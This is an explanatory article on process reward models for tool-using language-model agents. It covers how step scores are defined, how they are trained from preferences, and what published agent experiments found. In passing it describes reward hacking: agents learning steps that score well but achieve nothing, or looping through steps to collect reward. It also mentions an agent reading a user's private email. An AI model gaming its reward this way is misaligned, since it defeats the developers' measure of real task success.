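# Reward models that score an agent's next step, and how agents are trained on the scores

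## What a process reward model does

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores a single step of a longer task, based on the record of the task so far. Researchers first built such models to check worked solutions to mathematics problems line by line. They now also build them for agents, which are language models that use tools to do jobs with many steps, such as clicking through web pages, running searches or editing code. Developers can have the agent propose several options for its next step and carry out only the one with the highest score (best-of-N), or they can train the agent on the scores so that it proposes better steps.

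### The agent loop

Suppose an agent is told to buy a red kettle for under $30. It has searched a shop's website and received a page of results. It can now open the page for a $27 kettle, open the page for a $34 kettle, or search again with different words. It picks one of these, and the website returns a new page. The agent then chooses again, using that page and everything it received before. This continues until it buys something or gives up.

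*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the loop down with o for observations and a for the agent's outputs. The history at turn t is

h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t),

where o_0 is the task itself. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing steps, in this case the language model. It assigns a probability to each possible step given the history, and the agent draws its next step a_t from those probabilities. The environment then returns a new observation, which depends on the history and the step and may be partly random. One whole attempt, from the first step to the last, is a trajectory.

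In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, the situation an agent acts from is called its "state". For a language-model agent, the state is the history. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which describes the same loop for coding agents, defines it as the prompt plus all tool calls and their outputs so far. Within a step, the model usually writes some reasoning before it acts, so *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) distinguishes the tokens (word fragments) within a turn from the turns within a task. The PRMs described here score turns.

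### Why one reward at the end teaches slowly

In the simplest kind of training, the agent receives only an outcome reward, a single score for the result of the trajectory. For the kettle task, this could be 1 if the agent orders a red kettle for under $30 and 0 otherwise. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* assigns this reward to the last token of the trajectory and zero to every earlier token.

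Suppose the agent takes twenty steps and fails. It may have opened the wrong page at step 4 or left the colour menu on blue at step 17, or every step may have been sensible and the kettle sold out. The reward is 0 in each case, so it doesn't show which step to change, and an algorithm that learns from the result alone will tend to discourage all twenty. If the agent instead wanders through six irrelevant pages and then buys the right kettle, training reinforces the wandering too. Working out which steps led to the result is the credit assignment problem, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) illustrates by asking which moves on a Go board led to winning the match.

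Outcome rewards eventually work, because good steps appear in successful trajectories more often than bad ones do, but learning from them takes many trajectories. If one step leads to success 60% of the time and its alternative 50%, the agent needs roughly 200 attempts at each before the gap between the two success rates is twice its standard error. Those attempts settle only one decision, at a history the agent may never meet again in exactly that form. A neural network generalises across similar histories, so in practice it needs fewer attempts per decision than this calculation suggests, but *RSPO* (2026) still describes slow convergence as the usual result when a multi-turn agent learns from outcome rewards alone.

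A process reward is a score for a single step. If each of the twenty steps has its own score, training can discourage the agent from leaving the colour menu unset at step 17 without discouraging the good search at step 2, provided the scores are accurate.

### Action value and advantage

Two quantities from reinforcement learning make "how good is this step" precise. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected outcome if the agent takes step a after history s and then carries on with its own policy. If the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, Q is simply the probability of success. The advantage is how much better a step is than the policy's average from the same history:

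A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each step. Here are some invented numbers for the kettle agent at its results page.

| Candidate step | Probability under the policy | Action value Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the $27 kettle | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.16 |
| Open the $34 kettle | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.34 |
| Search again | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.04 |

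The average V is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.64. Searching again leads to success more often than not, but it is slightly worse than the agent's average step. Only the advantage, 0.6 − 0.64 = −0.04, shows this.

These values depend on both the step and the agent's policy. An agent that opens the $34 page, notices the price and goes back loses little, so the step might have an action value of 0.75 for that agent. The value would be close to 0 for an agent that buys whatever it opens, because after the same click it will almost certainly fail the task.

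Choudhury defines a PRM for agents as this action value. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from preferences, instead uses the term for models that predict whether each reasoning step is correct. The textbook distinguishes these from value functions, which predict how much reward is still to come. For example, a well-worded search for a red kettle is a correct step, but its action value is near zero if the shop stocks none.

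Scorers also differ in the input they receive. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), on agents that analyse data, treats the agent's reasoning, its action and the resulting observation as one step. It scores each step given the history, and adds up or averages the step scores to score a whole trajectory. In *RLAnything* (2026), the PRM for a computer-use agent is a language model that can read images. It receives a summary of all earlier actions, the two most recent screenshots and the action taken between them, so its score for a click can reflect the click's immediate result. A scorer that has to choose among the three kettle steps before the agent takes any of them has less information, because it can't use their results.

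### Preferences, GRPO and DPO

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. It assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two options and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If opening the $27 kettle has a score of 2.0 and opening the $34 kettle 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the model predicts that a judge will prefer the cheaper kettle about 82% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted probabilities fit the judges' actual choices. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing, and a Bradley-Terry score taken alone is not a probability of success.

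Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training agents, has the policy attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. It then makes the steps of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. If the only reward is for the outcome, GRPO credits or penalises every step of an attempt equally.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model. DPO can still use a PRM to decide which output is preferred, as in the online version that Choudhury uses, where the agent produces two responses and the PRM ranks them.

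### From robot clips to agent steps

Learning a reward from human judgements, and then training on it, is older than language-model agents. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents this way. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to assign a reward to each moment so that the clips' total rewards predicted these choices. The agents never received the true reward, and people judged less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots came close to agents trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward formula, from 900 comparisons that took under an hour to collect. Atari was harder, and the agent trained on human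 comparisons failed to get past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

A year later, Leike and colleagues made this into a research programme. They proposed reward modelling as a way to build agents that act as their users intend. The system learns a reward function from the user's feedback, then uses reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that earns the reward. The user only has to evaluate outcomes, which they assumed to be easier for many tasks than producing the right behaviour, and the algorithm does the credit assignment. They warned that if the feedback takes the form of values or advantages, the user has to do the credit assignment instead. The warning applies to a PRM trained on human verdicts about steps, because someone who prefers the $27 kettle to another search must already have a view of where each of them leads.

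Scoring steps became its own research topic in mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two scorers that rated every line of a solution to a grade-school word problem. The outcome-supervised scorer learned from labels for whether the final answer was right. The process-supervised scorer learned from people who marked the first line with a major mistake, defined as a line that is false or that makes the correct solution unreachable unless the solver undoes it. When each scorer picked among 96 solutions from the same language model, the final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the outcome-supervised scorer and 14.1% with the process-supervised one. Among the chosen solutions with a correct final answer, 4.4% and 3.5% contained a bad line. Neither gap means much given the noise in the human ratings.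 Using a scorer at all made a larger difference. For a model trained first on human-written solutions and then on final-answer correctness, 12.1% of solutions with a correct answer contained a bad line when a majority vote among its samples chose the answer, compared with 3.7% when the outcome-supervised scorer chose. A learned scorer therefore improved the reasoning, and it could learn much of what it needed from outcomes.

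Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human step labels, far more than earlier work had, and found a clear advantage for process supervision on harder problems. Collecting that many labels is expensive. *LeanPRM* (2026) recounts how later projects, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, replaced the annotators with sampled continuations. The language model finishes the solution many times from a given line, and the share of correct answers becomes the label for that line. That share estimates the action value, so switching to these labels also changed what the score measured.

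From 2024 on, researchers applied step scores to agents that act in an environment. An early example, listed in *RSPO*, is StepAgent (2024), which gets its step rewards from comparison with expert trajectories. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) still calls PRMs largely underexplored for language-model agents, and argues that they are hardest to build for the agents that most need step-level evaluation.

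### Scoring actions instead of reasoning

Scoring an agent's step is harder than scoring a line of a proof. When a model writes the next line of a proof, the new state is always the old text plus that line. Choudhury points out that an agent's transitions are unknown and random. An agent that clicks on the $27 kettle may find that it is available only in green, or the page may fail to load. A search algorithm can generate possible continuations of a proof and score them all, but an agent cannot list the pages a shop will return. The reward model therefore has to score a click by its expected result, and even a good click will sometimes end badly.

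Actions can also be irreversible. A solver who writes a false line can cross it out, and Uesato and colleagues could generate 96 complete solutions and then choose among them, which worked slightly better than choosing line by line. An agent buying a kettle can't place 96 orders and then choose among them. Unless the developers have a copy of the shop for the agent to practise in, the score for "confirm purchase" is useful only if the agent gets it before clicking.

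An agent's step is seldom plainly right or wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where correctness is clear-cut, and says that a scorer's builders must estimate an action's correctness from eventual outcomes. If an agent shopping for a kettle searches again, it takes a little more time and may find a better one, but whether the search was wise depends on what the shop stocks and what the agent does next. Even where a step's logic can be checked, that may not be enough. *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers systems that retrieve documents to answer questions, requires its scorer to check both that a step follows logically and that the retrieved passages support it.

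These difficulties determine the order of work. Developers first decide what the score should mean, such as correctness, action value or advantage, because that determines which labels they need. They train the scorer on those labels, then test it on steps outside its training data to find its mistakes before an agent learns from them. After that, they update the agent with the scores. From then on they also need a measure independent of the scorer, such as a count of the red kettles under $30 that the agent bought, since an agent can learn steps that score well but achieve nothing (reward hacking). Choudhury repeats the cycle several times, collecting fresh trajectories and retraining the scorer each time, because an updated agent reaches histories unlike those the scorer was trained on.

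## Choosing what the score should measure

The kettle agent's developers have to decide what a high score should mean before they collect labels. It could mean that the step is correct, that success is likely after it, that it raised the chance of success, or that an overseer approves of it. These measures often agree, but a scorer trained on one can give a high score to a step that would score low on another.

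### Four meanings of a step score

A correctness score rates whether a step is valid and relevant given the history. In mathematics, a checker can judge a line without knowing which policy will write the next one, so the label still holds when the policy changes. Agents' steps are harder to judge this way. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, point out that after clicking the wrong button, an agent can often press the browser's back button and lose little. A correct step can also be useless, such as searching for a red kettle in a shop that stocks none. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, add that a language model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach the right answer.

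The action value is the chance of success after a step. It is tied directly to the result developers want, and they can estimate it from sampled continuations without human labels. However, it reflects both how good the step is and how good the agent's position already was, so almost any step has a high action value once the red kettle is in the basket.

The advantage is the value of a step minus the average value at that history, so it doesn't credit the step for how good the agent's position already was. It can be negative, which lets training discourage a step. It is also harder to measure, because it is a difference between two estimates. If the true chance of success is about 50%, an estimate from 16 attempts has a standard error of 0.125, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.18, which is larger than the effect of most single steps.

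An approval score is an overseer's estimate of how useful a step will be, made before anyone sees its consequences. The overseer may be a person or another model. Approval can also serve as a safeguard, because an overseer can object to things that the outcome reward ignores, such as an agent reading its user's private email to find a delivery address. But the score is limited by the overseer's foresight, so a clever step will get a low score if the overseer doesn't see its purpose.

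### Two steps that the meanings rank differently

Setlur and colleagues illustrate the gap between value and advantage with two steps from different states, one that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another that raises it by 0.20. In an invented version for the kettle shop, the agent has a red $27 kettle in its basket, a state from which it succeeds 85% of the time. It opens the returns policy, which uses up one of its limited steps and lowers its chance to 80%. In another attempt, it faces an empty page of search results, from which it succeeds 20% of the time. It wrongly concludes that the search box is broken and opens the "tea and coffee" menu instead, which raises its chance to 40%.

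| Score | Opening the returns policy | Opening the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Valid | Rests on a false claim |
| Action value | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Advantage | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Approval | High, if the overseer thinks the buyer would want to know | Depends on whether the overseer knows where the shop lists kettles |

If the only aim is to buy the kettle, training should reward opening the menu. Training changes how often the agent picks a step at a given history, so each step should be compared with the others available there. Opening the menu is better than the agent's usual choice at the empty page, while opening the returns policy is worse than its usual choice at the basket. Raw action values would reinforce both steps, and would reinforce opening the returns policy twice as strongly. With enough samples this would even out, because the better steps at the basket would be reinforced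 even more. Setlur and colleagues note that values and advantages give the same result in an idealised update that considers every possible step. Real training uses only a few steps from each history.

Adding up action values over a trajectory also rewards an agent for taking extra steps. An agent that has the kettle in its basket and spends ten steps looking at policies, reviews and photographs could collect 0.80 each time, for a total of 8, while an agent that buys immediately collects less than 1. Adding up changes in value avoids this problem, because the sum is the final value minus the initial one.

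It is less clear whether search should rank candidates by action value or by advantage. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial attempts, extends each with several candidate steps and discards all but the highest-scoring results. If the search has to stop soon, a candidate with a value of 0.80 is plainly better than one with a value of 0.40. If many steps are left, ranking by action value can fill the beam with mediocre continuations of one promising attempt and drop another that has just started to improve. When all the candidates come from the same history, as in best-of-N for a single step, value and advantage rank them in the same order because the same average is subtracted from each value.

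### Progress under whose continuation

A chance of success depends on who finishes the task. Setlur and colleagues argue that a step reward should measure the change in the chance of a correct final answer, but with a different policy doing the finishing from the one in training. They call it the prover. They train a model, which they call a process advantage verifier, to predict the prover's change in success rate, and combine its prediction with the ordinary action value:

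effective reward = Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a),

where π is the policy in training, μ is the prover and α sets the weight on progress. If the advantages in the kettle example were the prover's, opening the menu would outrank opening the returns policy only for α above 1.6.

Using the policy's own advantages as the score would add nothing in reinforcement learning, because the standard update from outcome rewards already changes the policy in proportion to them. A poor policy also fails from nearly every position, so its advantages are close to zero and do little to guide a search.

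A very strong prover has the opposite problem, because it succeeds from nearly every position, even after a useless step. When Setlur and colleagues trained on the action values of strong provers, the resulting policies only rephrased the question. The trade-off is easy to calculate for a prover that makes K attempts and keeps a correct one if there is any. Its chance of success is 1 − (1 − Q)^K, where Q is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Suppose a step raises Q from 0.20 to 0.40. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 0.59 to 0.87, which is a larger increase than the original 0.20. With K = 32, both chances exceed 0.999, so the increase is close to zero.

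In their theoretical analysis, a prover helps more when its advantages differ widely across the steps the policy proposes, and less when it ranks those steps in the opposite order from the policy. A prover does not have to be strong to help. They tested this on the MATH problem set with Google's Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In beam search, a prover with K = 4 worked better than one with K = 2 or K = 32, and the 27-billion model improved more with the 9-billion model as its prover than with itself as the prover.

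Beam search with the combined reward was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with a learned outcome scorer, and it needed between a fifth and two-thirds of the computation to reach the same accuracy. In reinforcement learning, training on the combined reward beat training on outcomes alone by more than 7% and needed about a sixth as many samples. The smallest model was the best prover for both policies trained this way, although each policy soon outperformed it.

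All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a prover needs only computation to resume from any line. To do the same for an agent, developers need a copy of the environment that they can reset to its state before and after each step.

### Promise and progress for agents

Xi and colleagues carried the idea over to agents in November 2025. Their method is called AgentPRM, like Choudhury's, but it is a different one. They call the action value "promise" and the change between consecutive steps "progress". A single model gives each step one score, M_t, and learns to match a target, Q̂_t, under two losses:

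L_Q = ½ (M_t − Q̂_t)²

L_A = ((M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1}))²

The total loss is L_Q + βL_A, with β = 1 in the experiments. Both losses use the same targets, so a scorer that matched every target would bring both to zero. The progress loss, L_A, only affects which errors the scorer makes. Scoring 0.1 too high throughout a trajectory adds nothing to L_A, but scoring 0.1 too high at one step and 0.1 too low at the next is penalized as a false drop of 0.2. The scorer still estimates action value, but the changes in its estimates from step to step should be more reliable.

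The targets come from temporal-difference estimation, which learns from the differences between a model's successive predictions. Xi and colleagues run 16 complete attempts at each task and never restart one from the middle. The final step's target is the actual outcome. For earlier steps,

δ_t = r_t + γM_t − M_{t−1}

Q̂_t = M_{t−1} + δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the immediate reward, which is zero before the last step, and γ discounts later values. λ controls how quickly the influence of later steps fades and is set to 0.95. With γ = 1, the target is the step's current score plus the later changes in score, each weighted a little less than the one before. If the scorer gives 0.6 to opening a listing and 0.4 to the next step, that drop lowers the target for opening the listing by 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Over repeated updates, information about the outcome spreads back to the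 early steps.

They tested the scorer on WebShop, BabyAI and TextCraft. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. In BabyAI, an agent follows instructions in a grid world, and in TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items from available ingredients. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with a beam search that keeps eight attempts and expands each with eight candidate steps. The promise-only scorer assigns a trajectory's final reward to each of its steps. The WebShop and TextCraft figures are success rates in per cent, and the BabyAI figures are average rewards on a scale of 100.

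| Task | Fine-tuned agent, no search | Outcome scorer | Promise-only scorer | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 46.0 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 67.4 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft | 29.8 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

Each test set has 100 tasks or fewer. The WebShop gain is too large to be noise, and the TextCraft gain probably is too, but the BabyAI gain over promise alone is too small to distinguish from noise. The promise-only scorer also learned from different targets, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the progress loss, L_A. Xi and colleagues tested that effect more directly by removing L_A, and performance fell. They also used AgentPRM as the reward for reinforcement learning on BabyAI and TextCraft, where training was steadier than with the other scorers.

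Their comparison with sampled continuations is harder to interpret. Labelling steps by running 16 continuations from each one took 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and gave a slightly worse scorer, with 70.5% success on WebShop against 76.0%. But they labelled a step 1 if any continuation succeeded. A step with an action value of only 0.20 would get that label 97% of the time, so the labels barely distinguish it from a much better step, which is also the problem with an overly strong prover. Labelling each step with the share of its continuations that succeeded might have worked better.

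The progress measure also assumes that the environment responds predictably. Xi and colleagues use the previous step's action value as the value of the current position, which is exact only if the previous step had one possible result. Suppose the agent opens a listing with an expected success rate of 0.80, but the kettle turns out to be green and the chance of success drops to 0.20. The agent then goes back, which raises the chance to 0.30. Going back has an advantage of +0.10, but the change from the previous step's score is −0.50, so the measure penalizes a sensible step for a drop caused by the shop's stock. The paper's formal setting has no such chance events, but they do occur on live websites.

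### What people express when they compare behaviour

Developers who train a scorer on human comparisons also need to know what people were comparing. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, known as its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how close the decisions were to the best available ones. They measure this by regret:

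regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)] = −Σ A*(s_t, a_t),

where the asterisk means that the best possible policy takes over after the step. The best step at any history has zero regret and every other step has positive regret. An optimal advantage can therefore never be above zero, unlike the +0.20 for opening the menu, which compares that step with the agent's own average.

One of their examples compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the second, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall, which incurs a small penalty. Partial return ranks the first clip higher, while regret ranks the second higher, as most people presumably would.

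To test which model better fits real judgements, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game, in which a van earns or loses money on a grid, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average prediction loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which means they gave the choices people made a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Knox and colleagues also used each model to learn rewards from these preferences. Both led to near-optimal driving when there was plenty of data, and regret did so more often when there was little. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) includes a third model, change in expected return, which is close to progress in Setlur and colleagues' sense, and reports that it also fits human preferences better than partial return.

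The choice of preference model also affects what a scorer can learn from single steps. Under partial return, a constant added to every reward cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula when clips have equal length. But in tasks of variable length, that constant can reverse the goal. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world with a reward of −1 per move, where the best policy reaches the exit in as few moves as possible. If 2 is added to each reward, every move earns +1 and the best policy never leaves. Preferences based on regret rule out the second reward, because it would favour different moves.

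A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), shows that when people judge by regret but developers fit the scorer as if people judged by partial return, the scorer approximates the optimal advantage. Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward does no harm, since the same policies remain optimal, but it wastes computation because the agent could simply take the highest-scoring step each time. A learned approximation is riskier because, if its highest score at some history is above zero, an agent may find a loop of steps that returns to the same state with a positive total score, and repeat it for more reward.

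Regret shares a weakness with approval, since both rely on people to recognise a good decision when they see one. Leike and colleagues' warning about asking users to do the credit assignment applies here, especially in domains where the judges have little expertise.

### Scoring the action or the state it leads to

A scorer can also judge the state that a step produces, which is often easier. A page showing a $27 red kettle is better evidence than a link whose text mentions one. In mathematics, judging the step and judging the resulting state are equivalent. But an agent that must choose an action before taking it needs a world model to predict the state each action would produce.

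*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, published in September 2026, tests whether such predictions help a scorer choose between web actions. Earlier world models learned to reproduce the next page's structure or a summary of the page. According to the paper, a summary can omit the one change that matters, while a full page can bury it in unchanged text. Its world model instead writes a free-form description of the page that an action will produce. A judge model reads only this description and two real pages, one produced by that action and one by a different action from the same starting point. The world model receives its main reward if the judge picks the page that the action produced. On held-out examples, the judge was right 80.8% of the time. When the same base model was trained on the same data to reproduce the page's structure, the judge was right 47.8% of the time, no better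 than chance.

The study then gave these descriptions to a ranker based on Qwen2.5-7B. Each test item had one preferred action and four rejected ones, and the ranker had to rank the preferred one first.

| Information about the next page | Trained ranker | Ranker without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 42.8% |
| Predictions from WebWorld-8B, an earlier world model | 67.6% | 51.5% |
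| Predictions from the new world model | 72.7% | 54.7% |

The trained rankers share a base model, preference data and training method. The figures without predictions come from the published results of WebArbiter, an earlier web PRM, so the fairest comparison is between the two world models. The new one scores about five points higher with the trained ranker and about three points higher with the untrained one. A ranker can also do well without predictions. WebArbiter's own 7-billion-parameter model, trained to reason about the candidates before choosing, reached 74.6%.

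The study also tested GPT-4o as the agent on complete tasks from WebArena-Lite, which uses simulated websites. The agent succeeded on 13.9% of tasks when it proposed one action at a time, 21.8% when it proposed five and ranked them itself, and 28.5% when it was also given the predicted result of each. All three runs used the same software, so the gain from 21.8% to 28.5% is good evidence that the predictions helped this agent. But GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger agent may already anticipate more of what a click will do.

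For robots, a predicted state can be scored more directly by comparing it with a picture of the goal. In *NORA-1.5*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) trained a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. For each candidate sequence of movements, a world model predicts an encoding of the resulting image. The score depends on how close that encoding is to the goal image and, with half the weight, how close the candidate is to the movement in a human demonstration. They used the scores to form pairs of better and worse candidates, then trained the robot model on the pairs with DPO.

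Closeness to the final goal was a poor score by itself. On one set of simulated tasks, the success rate was 77.9% before DPO and 76.4% after DPO with this score alone. It reached 81.2% when the score was closeness to the demonstration, and 82.8% when both were used. Closeness to the goal did the most harm on a task that required moving one object near another without hitting obstacles, where success fell from 78.7% to 73.9%, probably because a picture of the finished scene doesn't show how to get there safely. Distance to the goal also differs from the value of an action, because a necessary step can take the agent further from its goal. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there.

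Predicted outcomes helped much more on a real robot arm, when Hung and colleagues compared the prediction with an image a few movements ahead instead of the final scene. Over 13 tasks with ten trials each, success was 56.9% before DPO, 57.7% after DPO with the demonstration score alone, and 70.0% after DPO with the demonstration and prediction scores combined. With the final scene as the goal, the combined score gave 61.5%. Hung and colleagues suspect the world model's long-range predictions are too noisy.

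## Training the scorer on comparisons between candidate steps

Once the kettle agent's developers have decided what a high score should mean, they need labelled steps to train the scorer on. These labels are often preferences between candidate steps, because judges often find it easier to compare steps than to rate them individually.

The developers start from a fixed history, such as the page of search results, and collect several candidate next steps, usually by sampling from one or more language models. They then obtain a preference for one step over another, either from a judge or from an estimate of what each step leads to, and train the scorer to give the preferred step the higher score. A complete ranking of K candidates contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking the three kettle steps gives three pairs.

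### Fitting the scores

For each pair, the scorer reads the history once with the preferred step, a⁺, and once with the rejected step, a⁻. The Bradley-Terry loss is

L = −ln sigmoid(r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻)),

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. Suppose the scorer currently gives 1.2 to opening the $27 kettle and 0.2 to opening the $34 kettle, and the judge prefers the $27 one. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability of that choice is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. Had the judge preferred the $34 kettle, the probability would have been 0.269 and the loss 1.313.

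The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each score increases. Here it is −(1 − 0.731) = −0.269 for the preferred step and +0.269 for the rejected one. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one by the same amount. If training could change the two scores directly, an update with a step size of 1 would move them to 1.469 and −0.069. The predicted probability would rise to 0.823 and the loss would fall to 0.195. In practice, a neural network produces the scores, so training changes the network's weights, which also changes the scores of similar steps.

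The size of the push is one minus the probability that the scorer gives to the labeled preference. It is small when the scorer already agrees with the label and close to 1 when the scorer confidently disagrees. Wrong labels are therefore damaging, because they push hardest when the scorer had the pair right.

The loss also determines how far apart the scores should be. If four in five judges prefer the $27 kettle, the loss is lowest when the kettle's score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39, because the predicted probability that a judge prefers it is then 80%. If every judge prefers it, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the final gap depends partly on how long training runs.

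The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two steps that share a history, so it never compares a step at the results page with a step at the checkout. Adding 5 to every checkout score would not change the loss. Such a shift doesn't affect an agent's choice among candidates at one history, but it can cause problems when developers add up scores along a trajectory or compare scores from different points in a task. For the same reason, pairwise training cannot distinguish action values from advantages, which differ only by a constant at each history.

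### Where the preferences come from

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists human annotation, sampled continuations and automated judging as the common sources of step labels for reasoning in text. Developers of agents also get labels by assuming that the step an expert took is better than the steps a model would have taken instead.

| Source of the preference | Main cost | Typical error |
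|---|---|---|
| People compare the steps | Skilled time for every pair | They misjudge where a step leads |
| A language model compares the steps | A few cents per pair | It favours steps that merely look sensible |
| An expert's step against sampled alternatives | A demonstration of each task | Some of the "wrong" alternatives are valid |
| Results of attempts that took each step | Many runs in a copy of the environment | Luck, and successes that the step did not cause |

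Human comparisons can also serve as a check on a cheaper source. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, used them this way for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia or a medical library. At each step, such an agent either issues a query or gives its final answer. Xiong and colleagues ran untrained agents on 1,000 general questions and 1,000 medical exam questions, and kept the attempts that ended in a correct answer. At each history along those attempts, they sampled several candidate steps and had GPT-4o rank them by three criteria:

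- Sufficiency: if the history already contains enough to answer the question, answering is better than searching again.
- Utility: a query should be precise and directly relevant to the question.
- Non-redundancy: a query that brings in new information is better than one that rephrases an earlier query.

GPT-4o ranks the queries by these criteria before anyone sees what they return, so the result is an approval score. Xiong and colleagues turned the rankings into pairs and used the Bradley-Terry loss to train a scorer on them, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Medically trained co-authors judged some of the medical steps, and the scorer matched their judgments 85.8% of the time. All the histories came from attempts that ended well, so the training data had few examples of an agent that needs to recover from a bad start.

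The study trained the scorer on the pairs and used it to pick the best of ten candidate steps while the agent worked. It also used the same pairs to train the agent directly through DPO, which raised the F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of the study's own search agent by an average of 3.92%. The scorer may also work with agents it wasn't trained on. When it chose steps for GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on the medical questions rose from 76.8% to 78.1%, although a gain of that size on 1,273 questions could be noise.

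Xiong and colleagues also trained scorers on other labels. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, agents reached an F1 score of 57.9% with the scorer trained on GPT-4o's rankings, 55.6% with one trained only on final outcomes, and 49.6% with one trained on sampled continuations. Their explanation for the lowest score is that a language model has often memorized the answer. It can issue a useless query, ignore the results and still answer correctly, and the query then gets a good label. A very strong prover causes a similar problem, because it succeeds whatever step came before. The test used 1,000 questions, so the drop to 49.6% is probably real, but the gap between GPT-4o's rankings and final outcomes is too small to settle which is better.

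A scorer trained on GPT-4o's rankings also needed more examples in a specialised field. Training it on 250 examples improved the agent on general questions, but on medical questions it made the agent perform worse than it did without a scorer. The agent did best on medical questions when the scorer was trained on 1,000 examples.

### Pairs from the agent's own results

Results are better evidence about an agent's steps in shopping than in question answering, because an agent can answer a question from memory but can't buy a product that way. Choudhury derived preferences from results in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. He had the agent attempt the same tasks repeatedly. When several attempts shared the same history up to some point, he averaged the outcomes of the attempts that took each next step. He made two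 steps a preference pair if their averages differed by at least a margin, δ.

A margin removes some noise, but it also removes some real differences. Suppose two steps each lead to success half the time, and the developers run 16 attempts from each. Without a margin, the two averages will differ by chance 86% of the time, and each such difference creates a meaningless preference. With δ = 0.3, this happens only about 11% of the time. But with the same margin and number of attempts, the useful comparison between opening the $27 kettle (action value 0.8) and searching again (0.6) would appear in the data only about 30% of the time.

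Choudhury expected the pairs to be helpful, because the developers would only use the scores to rank steps. He compared a scorer trained on pairs with one trained to predict the average outcome Q̂ directly, using the loss

L = −[Q̂ ln Q + (1 − Q̂) ln(1 − Q)],

where Q is the scorer's prediction. With 70,000 attempts to learn from, the two scorers produced agents with similar success rates.

He suggests that the reason is the amount of data. A history that the agent visits once provides an absolute label for the step it took there, but no pair. Few histories come up more than once, so the pairwise scorer had far fewer examples. Most of its pairs also probably came from the early steps of a task, because two attempts stop sharing a history as soon as they differ. The result therefore shows that pairwise training has a practical disadvantage when the pairs have to come from complete attempts,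 but it doesn't show that the two losses are equally good with equal data. Developers could avoid the disadvantage by restarting the environment from one history and trying several steps there.

### Web-Shepherd's expert steps and checklists

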